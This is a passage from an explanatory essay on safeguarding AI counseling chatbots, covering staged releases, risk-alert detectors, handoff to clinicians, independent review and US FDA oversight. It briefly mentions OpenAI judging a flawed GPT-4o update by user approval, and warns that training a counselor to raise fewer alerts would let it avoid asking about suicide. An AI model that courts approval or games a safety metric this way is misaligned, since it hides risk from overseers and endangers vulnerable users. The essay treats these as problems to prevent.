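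Staged release catches unpredicted harm that shows up in average outcomes, but it can miss harm that is severe and rare. If an update doubled the rate of some severe harm from one user in 10,000 to two, there would still be a 64 percent chance that none of 2,200 users on the new version would suffer it.

Many app makers also rent their language model from another company, which may retire it and leave them with no unchanged version to compare with the new one. Rollwage and colleagues tried four models in their system and found that quality varied much less with Limbic's layer around the models than when the models worked alone. This suggests that a tightly controlled counselor may keep its quality when the model changes, though it may also improve less when given a better model.

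The FDA has also suggested "shadow deployment," in which new software runs silently during real care and staff compare its answers with what the clinicians did. This works for reading scans, but not for counseling, because a silent chatbot can't have a conversation. OpenAI tried its flawed GPT-4o update on a small group first, but judged the trial by users' approval. It is hard to find published examples of AI counselors released in stages, with rules for stopping if users get worse.

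### Alerts and transfer to a person

Some users will do badly with any version. In human therapy, alerts about clients who are not on track improve outcomes modestly, and an AI service can send similar alerts to a clinician.

In Limbic's new American service, Unpacked, a voice AI gives 20-minute CBT sessions by phone to people with depression or anxiety who are on Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older Americans. The software screens what patients say and sends those at risk to a person instead of the language model. It also checks each draft reply before speaking it. Clinicians review patients' progress and the content of sessions, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*. They also get safety alerts in real time and can take over treatment. Limbic doesn't accept people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis, dementia or eating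 disorders, so the service doesn't treat many of the patients for whom alerts would matter most.

In the published tests, Limbic's detector for suicidal thoughts and risks to others had an F1 score of 0.69, which alone doesn't show how many dangerous messages it misses. A detector with that score could miss nearly half of them while raising no false alarms (recall of 0.53, perfect precision), or catch them all while nearly half its alarms are false (perfect recall, precision of 0.53). This difference matters for safety, so a company should publish both precision and recall. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) reports that the agency's outside advisers also asked for attention to false negatives, the cases that a system misses.

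False alarms are common even with a good detector, because most messages are harmless. Suppose one message in 1,000 indicates danger, and the detector catches 90 percent of those while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest. In 100,000 messages, it will catch 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and raise 999 false alarms, so about one alert in 12 is real. A tired clinician may start to skim the alerts.

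A detector that reads single messages can also miss someone who gets slowly worse without writing anything alarming. Regular symptom questionnaires would catch some of these people, but not those who stop answering or who feel wonderful because they are becoming delusional. The advisers also suggested a single-tap button for reaching help and a plan that the patient and a clinician agree on before treatment starts. Both give people a way to get help even if the software detects nothing.

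The transfer can also fail if nobody answers or the user has to explain everything again to a stranger. General chatbots usually have no clinician on duty, so they can only urge the user to contact a crisis line or someone they trust.

Training an AI counselor to produce fewer alerts would be a mistake, because the easiest way to do that is never to ask about suicide. As with Google's penalty, the problem would remain, but the company would no longer see it.

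### Review by people who don't profit from use

All these checks depend on someone being willing to act on a bad result. A company that sells subscriptions has a reason to keep a popular version, and it can choose practice cases that its chatbot will pass. Outside reviewers could write cases that are kept secret from the company, read a random sample of conversations, and see the results for everyone who started, including those who quit.

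The FDA's advisers called for high-quality trials, run by independent investigators over a substantial period. They also doubted that a waiting list is a suitable comparison for this kind of product, though several trials of AI counselors used one. Independent trials of AI counseling have begun to appear, but they usually test one version of a product, which may have changed by the time the results come out. Reviewers can also miss whatever the company doesn't show them.

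Changing how companies earn money could also help. Medicare will pay for Unpacked through a program called ACCESS, which bases payment on patients' outcomes. Limbic therefore has less reason to prolong treatment than a company that charges by the month. But paying for results can distort the scores, as it can with human therapists, so someone outside the company should collect at least some of them.

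### What US regulators require

Federal rules don't require any of this for most AI counselors. The FDA regulates software by its intended use, and a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a condition. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025) explains that most mental health apps are sold as wellness products, which the agency has not reviewed. The committee's November 2025 meeting also did not cover widely available AI tools, although many people use them for emotional support.

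Medical device makers must report certain injuries and malfunctions. They can also ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes, so they don't need a new application for each one. For an AI counselor, such a plan could set out the tests an update must pass and how the company will watch for harm afterward. But *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a page from an app company, reports that as of September 29, 2026, none of the 1,614 authorizations on the FDA's list of AI devices was for a generative AI mental health product.

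The FDA is still deciding what to ask for, and in August 2026 it published a discussion paper with 26 questions about generative AI in medical devices. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, says the agency is considering an approach modeled on how doctors train and keep their licenses. A device would have to pass tests of knowledge and safety, then perform well in realistic clinical conditions. After release, the maker might repeat the tests periodically and have clinicians review a sample of the device's work. The agency may accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterward, though Lenz says it has been reluctant to do this in the past. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says that the paper is not guidance and changes no policy.

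An FDA pilot called TEMPO does require companies to monitor their devices. Selected companies can offer devices to patients in the ACCESS program without prior authorization, and in return they must collect and report data on how the devices perform, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*. Limbic is one of four participants so far, and the agency plans to choose up to 40. The pilot is a kind of staged release, but its published terms don't require companies to compare each update with the previous version.

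In 2025, Illinois banned AI from providing therapy, though licensed therapists can still use it for tasks such as keeping records. California requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts. Neither law requires companies to find out whether users get better.

### Cost, delay and clinicians' mistakes

The FDA received conflicting advice in more than 500 comments on its paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment, but patient groups want broader oversight, MedTech Dive reports.

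The basic checks are not very expensive, though cost is a serious objection for a small company. If a clinician takes half an hour to score a session and costs $100 an hour, scoring 200 sessions costs $10,000. In the alert example, reading all 1,089 alerts at two minutes each would take about 36 hours. The 100,000 messages in that example represent about 2,000 hours of counseling, if a user sends about 25 messages per half-hour session. Trials with thousands of users cost more, so it makes sense to reserve them for major updates and services with many users.

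Testing also slows improvement. If an update is better, everyone who keeps the old version for six weeks loses something. But the loss is usually small, since one version is unlikely to be much better than the last, and those people still have a counselor in the meantime. A harmful update given to everyone at once could hurt far more people. Speed matters more when the current version has a dangerous fault. A company should be able to fix that immediately, or go back to an earlier version, and run the comparison later. Speed also matters more for a first release to people who would otherwise get no help.

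Clinicians rarely foresee which clients will get worse, but they can supervise an AI without making such predictions. It is much easier to check whether a chatbot asked about suicide, noticed a contradiction or encouraged someone to stop taking medication. For less clear judgments, two clinicians can score the same session without seeing each other's ratings, and the company can later compare their scores with how the clients did.
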